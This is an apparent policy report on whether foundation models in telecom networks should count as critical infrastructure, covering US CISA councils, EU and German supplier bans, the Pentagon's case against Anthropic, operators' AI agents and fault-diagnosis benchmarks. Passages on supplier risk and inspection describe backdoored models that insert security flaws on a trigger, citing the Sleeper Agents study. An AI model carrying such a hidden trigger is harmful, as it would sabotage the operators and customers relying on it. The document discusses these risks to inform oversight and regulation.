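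The programme also gives CISA's director more control over membership. Industries used to choose their own representatives. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, lead agencies can now recommend members, but the director makes the final decision. Hayden says the director can add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could therefore presumably invite OpenAI or Anthropic into the information technology or communications sector without waiting for a presidential memorandum.

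The councils only advise, so joining one would mean less than "designation" suggests. A seat lets a company talk to officials and other members, but creates no new duty to secure its models or keep them available. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by another former CISA official, warns that tighter federal control could make industry discussions less candid. She also notes that the founding notice leaves out many of the old system's rules on ethics, meetings and records, which will probably appear in later bylaws.

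For telecom, a cross-sector council still looks more useful than a separate AI sector. An AI sector's council would consist mainly of AI companies, while a cross-sector one could include the operators that use their models, the cloud companies that resell them and the vendors that build them into network software. Members could discuss how much notice an operator needs before a model changes, or run an exercise in which several operators lose the same model on the same day. A formal sector does have an advantage, since participation in a cross-sector council would be voluntary and a future administration could let the programme lapse. But a cross-sector council needs much less agreement within the government.

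### Disputes over the lead agency

Hayden and Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, expect the most advanced models or their developers to be covered eventually. Hayden thinks this could happen through a new sector or the existing ones. He predicts a bureaucratic fight over who would lead, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have become more prominent in AI policy under the Trump administration. He saw similar arguments over space, where every agency had to agree on the "owner" before a designation could proceed.

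Kolasky's main doubt is about sectors in general. He told CyberScoop that the existing 16 are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning", so telling AI companies to work like the others would not mean much. GAO found gaps in the sectors' first AI risk assessments, which supports his view, although the agencies had just 90 days to write the assessments and CISA's initial guidance was incomplete.

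He also stresses that every sector must understand its own dependence on AI. *Load-Bearing*, which he co-wrote, warns that as AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when something goes wrong. It calls for protections soon, before changes become too expensive. This warning applies to the move from version A of the control centre, in which an engineer approves each change, to version B, in which an agent acts alone. The operator decides whether to make that move, so the communications sector is a better place to address it than an AI sector.

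The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, raises the more basic objection that almost anything can already count as critical infrastructure, and that a policy with such unclear boundaries is unfit for regulating AI. This objection is strongest against the broad proposal, which would put a chip factory and a chatbot company in one sector. It matters less if the aim is only to share warnings, since a company that only arguably belongs in the sector loses little by receiving them.

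Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote *The Invisible Backbone*, prefers CISA as the lead agency because it already manages eight sectors and coordinates across the government. However, CISA has lost about a third of its staff under President Trump and has cut back its help to infrastructure operators, according to McKay's *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (2026). In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. CISA also was not among the agencies that first received access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws.

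DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that CISA set out plans in October for a year-long review of its services. If free services are the main benefit of sector status, a 17th sector would have to share a smaller supply of them with the other 16. The American Security Project does ask for more money and staff for CISA along with the designation.

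The administration has shown little interest in a separate AI sector. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, regards AI as something that critical infrastructure produces. "The things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," he said, giving communications infrastructure and data centres as examples, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He also wants the agency to focus more on the specific systems whose loss would do the most harm and less on whole industries. His view leaves some room for the data centre proposal but little for the broader one. Under his approach, a telecom company's core network and the software that controls it, including an AI agent, could also count as critical without the agent's developer being treated as critical everywhere else.

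The White House has set up an AI task force meant to protect Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks. On 2 November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that officials had left CISA out of public discussions of the group. In late November, the White House promoted a coordinated effort to protect critical infrastructure that includes modernising federal systems (*President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the president does not appear to have made AI a critical infrastructure sector or chosen an agency to lead one.

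## The case for restricting untrusted suppliers, as with network equipment

American proposals for an AI sector treat model providers as companies that the government should protect, but governments have treated some other telecom suppliers as a threat. Over the past decade, many governments have restricted the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, mainly because the Chinese state could influence the companies, and much less because anyone had found sabotage in their products. That possibility makes both companies high-risk suppliers, however good their equipment is.

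The argument carries over fairly naturally to foundation models. If a hostile government had power over the developer of a control centre's model, it could learn where the network is weak or cause an outage.

### How governments restricted network equipment

In January 2020, EU governments agreed on a "5G toolbox" of eight strategic and eleven technical measures. Each country was supposed to assess its suppliers and keep high-risk ones out of the most sensitive parts of its 5G network, such as the core. The toolbox also encouraged operators to use more than one supplier.

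But it was voluntary. By June 2023, only 10 of the 27 member states had restricted high-risk suppliers, according to the European Commission. Most member states now have laws that allow restrictions but apply them unevenly, according to the Commission's 2026 proposal for binding rules. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal* cites an official estimate that about 32% of the EU's 5G radio equipment still comes from vendors that such rules could affect.

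In January 2020, the UK decided to ban Huawei from the core of its 5G networks and limit it to 35% of the less sensitive parts. Six months later, it decided to remove Huawei from 5G entirely. New American sanctions had cut Huawei off from American chip technology, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre no longer felt able to vouch for equipment built with replacement chips. Operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and have to remove all of it by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the year's decisions would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

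The UK government had no legal power to enforce its restrictions on Huawei until the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, and it issued legal directions to 35 operators only in October 2022. At the same time, it postponed the deadline for removing Huawei equipment from core networks from January to December 2023. BT, the largest operator, missed the later deadline too.

Ministers could probably already use the 2021 Act to restrict a foundation model. The Act lets them restrict operators' use of "goods, services or facilities" that a designated vendor supplies, provides or makes available, if national security requires it. A hosted model is a service, and "makes available" might cover a free download. So the UK would not need to classify models as critical infrastructure to keep an untrusted one out of its phone networks.

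The US telecom regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has published a "Covered List" of risky equipment and services since 2021. It can add an item only after Congress or a national security body has found an unacceptable risk. Operators may not spend federal subsidies on listed items, and the FCC no longer authorises new telecom equipment from Huawei or ZTE. The list also includes software. In 2022 the FCC added the antivirus products of the Russian company Kaspersky, even though Kaspersky could have objected, much as a model developer could, that its products were neither communications equipment nor communications services.

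Congress also agreed to pay smaller operators to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. It provided $1.9 billion in December 2020, but operators asked for about $5.6 billion. The FCC put the programme's cost at $4.98 billion, so at first it could refund only about 40% of the costs it had approved. Many operators needed extensions to finish the work. Congress authorised the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024, nearly five years after it passed the original law.

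### Germany's critical components

German law comes closest to addressing whether a model can itself be critical infrastructure, because the interior ministry can name an individual product as a "critical component". When this category was introduced in 2021, an operator had to notify the ministry before first using such a component and supply a declaration from the manufacturer that it was trustworthy. The ministry could then forbid the component.

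For Huawei and ZTE, the ministry instead reached agreements with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica Deutschland in July 2024. The three operators must remove Chinese components from their 5G cores, where they already relied mainly on other suppliers, by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they must also replace critical functions of the Chinese software that manages their radio and transport networks, but they can keep the Chinese antennas.

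This compromise is a useful precedent for AI. Germany worried more about the software that can control thousands of masts than about the masts themselves, and a fault-repair agent works at the same level as that software. The German regulator's list of critical functions for 5G includes network management and orchestration (the automatic control of a network's software). In version B of the invented control centre, the agent changes the network without waiting for an engineer, so it would probably perform a critical function. The ministry would have a fairly good case for naming the agent's model a critical component, at least if the model ran on the operator's own servers.

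However, "critical" in this law mostly means that the government can forbid the product. If the ministry named Gemma, the open-weight model that AT&T adapted for telecom work, a critical component, Google would not have to fix its faults, keep publishing new versions or help operators that depended on it. German telecom law also provides for certifying critical components before operators first use them, which could improve testing. But certifiers developed their methods for equipment and conventional software, and an operator that retrained its model every few months could spend much of its time waiting for certificates.

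### The proposed Cybersecurity Act 2

On 20 January 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing this patchwork with an EU regulation, the Cybersecurity Act 2. It would cover suppliers to 18 critical sectors and require telecom operators to remove high-risk suppliers' products from the most sensitive parts of their 5G networks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026).

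The rules on suppliers deal with "non-technical risk". This is the likelihood that a foreign country could influence a supplier in a way that might disrupt a service, compromise a product or leak data. In the original text, the Commission could designate a whole country if it posed "serious and structural" risks of this kind. It would consider whether the country:

- makes companies report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them;
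- lacks independent courts or democratic controls that could correct such practices;
- is a base for state-controlled hackers and does not cooperate in stopping them.

The first of these describes China quite closely, since Chinese law has, since 2021, required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. If a country were designated, every company established in it or controlled from it would automatically be high-risk. A supplier could apply for an exemption, but in *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*, CMS expects the standard of proof to be difficult to meet.

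The Commission could also restrict a single company without designating its country. It would first have to hear the company and show exceptional circumstances and a significant risk to the economy or society of at least three member states. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes Cybersecurity Act 2*, high-risk suppliers would also lose access to cybersecurity certificates, EU standards work, and public contracts and EU-funded projects that involve key assets.

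#### Key assets, deadlines and fines

The ban would apply to "key ICT assets", where ICT stands for information and communication technology. In most sectors, the Commission would identify these assets after a risk assessment. It would consider how essential they are, how much damage an incident could do and whether only a few suppliers make them. It has already chosen the telecom assets, which the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) list:

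- in 5G networks, the core, the radio network, and the software that runs and automates virtual network functions;
- in fixed networks, the core, the network management system, and the transport and access networks;
- in satellite networks, the core, the management system, the ground stations, and the encryption products that protect commands to satellites.

Mobile operators would have to remove high-risk suppliers' components from these assets within 36 months of the Commission publishing the relevant list of suppliers. The Commission would set the deadlines for fixed and satellite networks later. It could also update the list of assets as technology changes, so the ban could extend to 6G, as Cullen International notes.

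An operator that kept using a banned component could face a fine of up to 7% of its group's worldwide annual turnover. For a group with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €2.8 billion, compared with €800 million for a 2% fine under NIS2. Authorities could also ask for the operator's spectrum rights to be withdrawn, which would put a mobile company out of business.

The Commission could also impose milder measures, with fines of up to 1% or 2%, such as requiring operators to disclose their suppliers, use several suppliers, or stop sending data abroad for processing. Hogan Lovells notes that the data restrictions could cover operational and commercial data as well as personal data. An operator might then be unable to send its network alarms to a model hosted in the United States, even if nobody considered the provider high-risk.

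#### The state of negotiations

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states have an equal say in whether to adopt it, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026). Hogan Lovells expects adoption in 2027 at the earliest.

Member states have already pushed for two large changes to the draft. They want the 36-month deadline to vary with the security risk, the state of each network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. In late November they reportedly also dropped the power to designate countries. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), citing Politico, attributes this to fear of Chinese trade retaliation. Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) reports that China had objected to the draft at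 the World Trade Organization in June and called the proposed criteria arbitrary.

Regulators could still ban individual companies' equipment, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026). Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the withdrawal because he thinks the EU loses influence if it won't name its adversaries. Parliament could therefore try to restore country designation.

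The change would make little difference to Huawei, which every government already has in mind, but it matters more for AI. Country designation would have made every Chinese developer high-risk automatically, including new ones. If the Commission has to assess each company, it would need separate cases against Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and any later entrant.

### Whether a model is an ICT component

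The ban covers "ICT components", which the European Commission defines as ICT products, services or processes that an organisation may use in operating its software or hardware. These services include anything that consists mainly of processing information using network and information systems. A hosted model that turns alarms into a diagnosis does this, so the ban almost certainly covers it.

An open-weight model on the operator's own machines fits the definition of an ICT product, which is "an element or a group of elements of a network or information system". The definition doesn't require a sale, a contract or a physical object. The operator may not "use, install or integrate, in any form" components from high-risk suppliers. The argument that the developer never supplied a model that an engineer downloaded from a public website seems weak, because even a free model comes from its developer.

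It is less clear whether the ban covers adapted models. It includes components that contain banned components, so an Irish integrator could not avoid it by putting a banned developer's model inside its own fault-repair tool. If the integrator retrained the model until every parameter had changed slightly, a lawyer might argue that the tool no longer contained the original. A court would probably reject this, since most of the model's abilities would still come from the original training. But if a European company trained a new model partly on a Chinese model's answers, the new model would contain no Chinese component in any ordinary sense, although it might behave like the Chinese model in some ways.

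Whether the ban applies depends on how an operator uses a model, as well as on the product itself. An operator could keep a banned developer's model in a customer service chatbot, because the chatbot is not used to operate a key asset. Version B would clearly come under the ban if its agent could change the core. Version A, in which an engineer approves every change, probably would too, because the operator would be using the model's drafts to operate the core, even though the network could run without the model.

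The proposal would also help regulators find such models, because authorities could demand a machine-readable list of the software in an operator's network, including components nested several layers deep. But the definitions don't mention AI models, so the Commission would need to clarify that the list must include them.

### An operator with a Chinese model on its own machines

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers. Suppose a European mobile operator downloads one, fine-tunes it on records of past faults and runs it in its own data centre, where it repairs network faults without waiting for approval.

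This is generally legal under EU law today, although the operator has to manage the risks under NIS2. Under the proposed Cybersecurity Act 2, nothing would change until the developer became a high-risk supplier. The operator would then have up to 36 months to remove the model from its 5G network, or longer if the member states' position is adopted. It could switch to an open-weight model from Google, OpenAI or the French company Mistral, repeat the extra training and test the retrained model on past faults.

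Under the original text, the operator could not apply for an exemption because only the supplier can. The supplier has to pay a fee and show how it will prevent foreign interference. A developer that gives its model away has little reason to do this for one European phone company. Even if the operator had disconnected the server from the internet and limited what the agent could change, it would have no procedure for presenting those precautions as grounds for an exemption.

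That is a flaw in the proposal, because those precautions deal with much of the danger. The Commission's definition of non-technical risk includes disrupted services, leaked data and compromised products. The Chinese developer cannot switch off a copy on the operator's server, and it cannot receive data from that copy if the server has no outside connection. The operator depends on the developer for future versions, but it can keep using the old one while it looks for a replacement.

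The developer could still have compromised the model by training it to behave badly in rare situations, such as when an alarm contains a certain phrase. There is also some evidence that political content can affect a Chinese model's technical work. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended effect of training, but an operator still would not want its network configurations to depend on the political content of a request.

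An American hosted model has the opposite risks. A hidden trap may be less likely, but the provider receives the operator's data and can withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off two models, which is almost a textbook case of a foreign country influencing a supplier in a way that disrupts a service. For good political reasons, the EU is very unlikely to designate American providers as high-risk. But on the Commission's own definition, replacing a Chinese model on the operator's own server with an American hosted one would reduce only some of the operator's risks. An American or European open-weight model would be a better replacement.

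### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The clearest case of a government using a supply-chain rule against a model provider is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, an American company, as a supply-chain risk. The designation followed a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions.

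The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

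On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Governments restricted Huawei because a foreign state might make it act against its customers, whereas the Pentagon was worried about what Anthropic itself might do with its control over its models. Any provider of a hosted model has similar control, so the majority's argument could apply to all of them. This is a fair reason to keep hosted models out of some tasks, but it doesn't help a telecom regulator decide which providers to trust.

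As the California ruling suggests, a government can also use a security label to punish a company for a disagreement, and judges often hesitate to question a government's claims about national security. A telecom law should therefore require written criteria, evidence and a hearing before officials restrict a supplier. The proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 includes a version of all three for individual companies, although the Commission could shorten the hearing in urgent cases.

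The designation doesn't bind telecom operators as such. But an American operator that also works for the Pentagon would need to check whether it could use Claude in that work. If the same control centre served military and civilian customers, the operator might find it simpler to drop the model entirely.

### Equipment and models compared

The precedent of network equipment fits hosted models better than open-weight ones, as the table shows.

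| | Network equipment | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the operator's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of removal | Takes years and needs new hardware | Quick to disconnect, but the replacement needs testing | Quick to delete, but the replacement needs training and testing |
| Ability to inspect | Experts can examine code and hardware, with difficulty | Outsiders can mostly test only its answers | Experts can examine the parameters but cannot reliably predict behaviour from them |
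| Remote updates | The vendor writes them and the operator usually installs them | The provider can make changes without the operator | None, unless the operator installs a new version |
| Alternative suppliers | Very few for radio equipment | Several, mostly American | Several, many of them Chinese |

#### Ease of removal

Removing Huawei equipment is slow because engineers have to visit thousands of sites and replace hardware that would have lasted for years. In July 2020, the UK gave operators seven and a half years to do it. An operator can disconnect a model in minutes and could probably replace it within months, even with careful testing, though the new model may behave differently.

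This makes banning a model much cheaper than banning equipment, and makes an early ban less necessary. Governments had to act against Huawei before 5G networks were complete, because every new mast added to the cost of replacing its equipment. With models, they can wait for better evidence. However, any sudden removal would be dangerous for an operator that has let its engineers lose the skill to repair faults by hand.

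The 36-month phase-out also makes little sense for software. Anthropic retired one version of Claude a year after its release, so an operator could go through three versions of a distrusted provider's model before the deadline. If a government thinks a model could sabotage the core network, three years is far too long. A few months would be more sensible, with extra time for operators that can show they need it.

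#### Ability to inspect

From 2010, a centre in Oxfordshire examined Huawei's code under the supervision of a board that included British security officials. In 2019 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the risks. The centre had found serious engineering defects, which the National Cyber Security Centre did not attribute to Chinese state interference. The Oxfordshire centre also struggled to confirm that the code it had examined matched the code running in British networks.

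An open-weight model avoids that last problem, because an operator can easily check that its copy matches the published file. But nobody can read the billions of numbers in that file the way an engineer reads code. Testing can also miss harmful behaviour that was deliberately hidden. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. An operator that tested such a model only on 2023 prompts would not have found the flaws. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour.

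Because models cannot be inspected well, there is reason to care about who made them, which favours supplier restrictions. There is also reason to limit what any model can do, since a trusted company's model can have serious unintended faults.

#### Remote updates

Equipment vendors' engineers often have remote access for repairs, but a hosted model gives its supplier more control. The supplier could change how the model answers one operator's requests, and the operator might never notice. A government that distrusts a company enough to ban its antennas therefore has a stronger reason to ban its hosted models from the network core.

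The argument largely does not apply when an operator runs the model on its own machines. A hostile government would have to insert any backdoor before the developer published the model, without knowing which operators would use it or how they would retrain it.

#### Alternative suppliers

After a ban on Huawei and ZTE, European operators have to buy most of their radio equipment from Ericsson or Nokia, with Samsung as a smaller third option. The UK government set aside £250 million to attract other suppliers because it worried about relying on two companies. The market for foundation models has more suppliers, and a ban on Chinese developers would still leave several good alternatives.

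But most of the alternatives are American. A restriction meant to reduce Europe's dependence on one foreign country could increase its dependence on another, and push more operators towards the same few providers. The European Commission recognises that relying on a single supplier is a danger in itself, and its proposal would let it require operators to use several suppliers. That power would do more than a ban to protect networks if a trusted provider's popular model became unavailable.

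The proposal also contains a better way to treat open-weight models. The Commission could require organisations in critical sectors to process data on their own devices, separate parts of their networks, disable remote access to key assets and test their software. Outside auditors would check that they had done so. These measures suit a Chinese model running on an operator's own server well. But in telecom the draft would ban a high-risk supplier's components from key assets even if the operator took these precautions, because the Commission wrote those rules with Huawei's equipment in mind. The negotiators could fix this by letting an operator keep an isolated open-weight model under audited conditions, while banning hosted models from the same developer outright.

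## How much telecom networks depend on foundation models

All five positions have drawbacks, and whether those are acceptable depends first on what would happen to a network if its model failed. The public evidence suggests that most networks would keep running. Operators mainly use foundation models to deal with customers and help staff, and the best-documented agent that changes a live network adjusts radio capacity for big events. A wrong answer from a model is more dangerous than no answer, because one bad change to the core can take down a whole network within minutes.

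### What operators let the models do

Much of the public record concerns Deutsche Telekom. *Deutsche Telekom's OpenAI partnership has scaled from pilot to full production* (de Looper, 2026) describes the company as well ahead of Orange, Telefónica and Vodafone. Its adoption of foundation models is therefore a fairly good guide to the furthest any large European operator has gone, but a poor guide to the average operator.

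| What the AI may do | Operator and system | Model provider | Task and scale | Foundation model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to customers | Deutsche Telekom, Magenta AI Call Assistant | ElevenLabs and others | Translates and summarises live calls | Almost certainly |
| Advise staff | Deutsche Telekom, ChatGPT and related tools | OpenAI | More than 50,000 monthly users | Yes |
| Diagnose faults and help to fix them | Deutsche Telekom, MINDR | Google (Gemini) | Radio, transport and core networks; deployment planned for 2026 | Yes |
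| Change the network | Deutsche Telekom, RAN Guardian | Google (Gemini) | Radio capacity at large events | Yes |
| Change the network | Rakuten Mobile and T-Mobile, radio automation | Unclear | Adjusts radio networks within limits that people set | Unclear |

The call assistant works inside the network, so customers don't need an app. Fulde (2026) explains in *Deutsche Telekom reimagines phone calls with AI embedded in the network* that it was built to translate calls live, summarise them and help during the conversation. According to de Looper, AI fully resolves about half of the customer issues it handles, so the company still needs people for the rest. If the model stopped, some customers would wait longer and others would lose their translation. The network could still connect their calls if a call can continue without the assistant.

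Deutsche Telekom's employees use OpenAI's tools to draft messages, analyse data and search customer and network systems. But OpenAI's *How Deutsche Telekom is rewiring telecommunications with AI* (2026) attributes the live tuning of the mobile network to AI used "with various partners", without claiming that OpenAI's own models do it.

RAN Guardian, the agent that does change the network, uses Google's Gemini. RAN stands for radio access network, the masts and antennas that phones connect to. Geelen, who announced its launch for Deutsche Telekom in 2025, describes three agents working in sequence. The first searches online directories and social media for upcoming public events in Germany and estimates their size and location. The second checks whether nearby antennas can handle the crowd. The third reallocates capacity or adjusts the configuration, and records what it did. Deutsche Telekom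 has used the system at large events and Christmas markets, according to RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom details AI strategy at MWC 2026* (2026).

Like version B of the invented control centre, RAN Guardian can act without waiting for an engineer, but it has a much narrower job. It is a form of network optimisation, which the EU's draft guidelines mostly leave outside the AI Act's high-risk category. If it failed, phones at a crowded festival might slow down until an engineer made the adjustment, which used to take about an hour.

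In early 2026, Deutsche Telekom said that the agent had already identified 237,000 events that year and had cut the time to manage major ones from hours to about a minute. The company was also extending the system to its Czech and Croatian networks, according to TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026). Most of the 237,000 are probably events such as concerts and markets, since finding those is the agent's first step, so the figure doesn't show how often the agent changed a setting.

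MINDR matters more for critical infrastructure because it also covers the core network. Deutsche Telekom built it with Gemini to trace faults from one part of the network to another and help repair them. The company planned to deploy it later in 2026, though de Looper wrote in July as if it were already in use. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that by October the company was extending its agents from the radio network to the whole network but keeping human approval for critical changes. For those changes, MINDR still resembles version A.

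Ahmed Hafez, who leads Deutsche Telekom's work on AI in networks, said at a 2025 conference that the company's AI agents make most decisions themselves, but choose from a finite list of safe actions and log the results. A human team reviews their work and can stop them at any point, TelecomTV reported in *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025).

Other operators seem to be at a similar or earlier stage. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) reports that the industry is deploying agents to analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, while letting them act without people is a longer-term ambition. Saudi Arabia's STC Group, for example, aims for autonomous operations by 2030 (TelecomTV, *The week in AI-native telco (17-23 Oct 2026)*, 2026). In October, *Proof points for AI, not for telcos (Telco Diary)* (Blackman, 2026) found that AI had proved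 its value in telecom mostly in customer service, with some cases in radio networks. That is still a big change since June 2023, when BEREC, the body of EU telecom regulators, said that most AI systems in the sector were still in development (BEREC, 2023).

### Older AI and levels of automation

Some impressive automation figures may have little to do with foundation models. Deutsche Telekom's automated systems resolved about 70% of its network incidents in 2024, and the company's target is 90%. But it first presented RAN Guardian, which uses a foundation model, in March 2025, so older methods probably resolved most of those incidents.

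Those methods include fixed rules, such as restarting a radio unit whenever a certain alarm appears, and machine learning models trained for one task, such as predicting tomorrow's traffic. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)* (2026) traces fault diagnosis from these methods to large language models, the foundation models that work mainly with text. Operators still use the older methods alongside the newer ones. In 2025, Deutsche Telekom had 150 uses for predictive AI, which Hafez counted separately from generative AI. If a company such as Google withdrew Gemini, an operator's own rules and traffic forecasts would keep working.

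Other operators' systems are harder to classify. The Finnish operator Elisa credits AI automation with cutting network incidents by more than 80% (Tomás, 2026, *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*). Blackman (2026) reports in *AI-RAN cases start to stack (Telco Diary)* that Rakuten Mobile and T-Mobile have closed-loop radio systems, which measure the network, adjust it and measure again. Tomás (2026) reports in *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale* that Ericsson has about 15 customers in live deployments or trials of AI in radio networks. These reports cover AI in general, so they set only a rough upper limit on how much the networks depend on foundation models.

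These figures are also self-reported by companies, and none comes from a survey of operators. Even a good survey of automation levels would only partly show how much networks depend on foundation models. TM Forum, the industry association, grades networks from level 0, where people do all the work, to level 5, where the network runs itself. The grade depends on how much work people still do, regardless of which technology does the rest. A regulator would need to ask separately which functions use a foundation model and how long each could operate without it.

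### How well models diagnose faults

Operators have good reason to rely on a model only if it does the work well. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents troubleshoot networks, using 234 tasks based on real maintenance cases. Each agent had to choose commands, read the equipment's recorded replies and decide what to check next. The equipment came from several vendors, including Cisco and Huawei, which employs most of the researchers.

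In 126 tasks, the agent had to find the root cause of a fault and name the device, the affected part and the problem. In the other 108, it had to reconstruct the path that traffic took through the network. Each agent had one attempt at each task. Five human experts split the same tasks among themselves and took 40 to 60 minutes per task.

| | Correct root cause | Correct path |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 81% | 96% |
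| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 32% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17% | 27% |

GPT-5.5 came fairly close to the experts at tracing paths, but it found the full root cause less than half the time. None of the four agents solved more than 11% of the tasks in which someone had shut down a network interface, which sounds like an easy fault. One reason may be that an answer had to identify every fault to count as correct, and the 28 tasks had 60 shut-down interfaces between them. That rule is strict but reasonable, since turning one of two interfaces back on may not restore service.

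GPT-5.5 also did worse when information was missing. On 19 tasks, it scored 74% when a command could reveal the fault directly, but 37% when it had to infer the fault from other clues. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 74% in both cases, so not all models have this weakness.

In 47 of the 60 cases where GPT-5.5 found the right root cause, it had not collected all the evidence that the experts considered necessary. That measure is rather harsh, because CTBench recognises only one set of commands for each task. But an engineer in version A has to decide whether to trust a draft, and a correct diagnosis with little evidence is hard to distinguish from a guess.

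*TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study by ZTE researchers, tested eight models on tasks taken from agents' work on live networks. The models scored over 90% at recognising what a user wanted and picking out details such as equipment names, but only about 30% at writing a solution. The researchers conclude that the models are competent at diagnosing problems but fail at the work of a field engineer.

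CTBench gives little support to the first half of that conclusion. The two results probably differ because ZTE's test splits the work into steps and supplies the context for each, whereas the agents in CTBench had to find the evidence themselves. An operator's agent has to do the same when a real fault occurs.

These scores don't translate directly into failure rates on a working network. CTBench replays recorded data and doesn't have agents repair anything, and a fault may have several good solutions. A model used on its own often hallucinates when it diagnoses telecom faults, but operators can improve on it by organising the network data first and making the model follow fixed diagnostic steps, as the September paper on root cause analysis proposes. Newer models may also do better. For now, the results are a reason to keep people in charge of difficult faults, and engineers appear to be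 a slower but more accurate fallback.

### If the model becomes unavailable

AI services have become less dependable as more people use them. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that four major AI apps had six days of high disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026. Ookla, which tracks internet performance, counted a day as highly disrupted when American users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with a service. These counts are only a rough guide for telecom, because an app can fail while the connection businesses use keeps working.

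Losing a model does not normally stop traffic. Routers and masts keep using their last settings, so most of the harm comes from faults that occur before the model is working again.

Suppose the invented control centre has 12 serious faults a day and loses its model for six hours, when it can expect about three faults. In version B, the agent normally restores service in five minutes, while an engineer needs an hour. With three practised engineers on duty, each fault would last about 55 minutes longer than usual. If the operator had kept only one engineer and the faults occurred together, the last customers to be reconnected would wait three hours. In version A, the engineers already approve every repair, so they would lose only the time the model saves them on diagnosis and drafting.

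The number of practised engineers therefore matters more than how long the model is down. A second model would help too, if the operator had tested it beforehand. Version B also needs ordinary software that can finish or undo a change if the agent loses its model halfway through.

### If the model is wrong

A spare model helps little when the first one gives a wrong answer, because nobody knows to switch to it. In version A, the fallback is the engineer who reads the draft. If the model were as inaccurate as those in CTBench, the engineer would reject about half the drafts or more, and so would have good reason to stay alert. A more accurate model could weaken this check, because an engineer who finds that 98% of drafts are good may stop reading them carefully.

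Version B needs protections that work before anyone notices a mistake. The operator can limit the agent to a list of permitted actions, as Deutsche Telekom does, and let it change only one device at a time. Ordinary software can restore the old settings if traffic suddenly falls. Engineers also need a record of what the agent did. Deutsche Telekom's *How much should an AI agent be allowed to decide* (2026) similarly advises its business customers to build access rights, traceability and human approval into agents from the start.

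However, a list of safe actions may include some that are usually harmless but can be disastrous in a particular situation, such as deleting an apparently unnecessary line from a configuration file.

### What one deleted filter did to Rogers

On 8 July 2022, staff at the Canadian operator Rogers made a change like that, with no foundation model involved. Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, later published Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review of the outage that followed.

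Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade of its core network. While tidying configuration files, staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which connect the core to the rest of the network. The filter had limited how much routing information reached the core. Routers use this information to decide where to send traffic. Without the filter, the core routers received far more of it than they could process and crashed within minutes.

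A 26-hour outage left more than 12 million customers without service. Mobile, home phone and internet connections failed together because they shared one core network. Emergency calls and electronic payments also failed.

Rogers had procedures to prevent this. It had rated the whole upgrade as high risk, but an algorithm lowered the rating to "Low" for the sixth phase because the earlier phases had gone well. The change then needed no laboratory test, extra scrutiny or senior approval. Xona Partners found that this went against industry norms. An operator could easily make the same mistake with a model by dropping checks on its work after months of good drafts.

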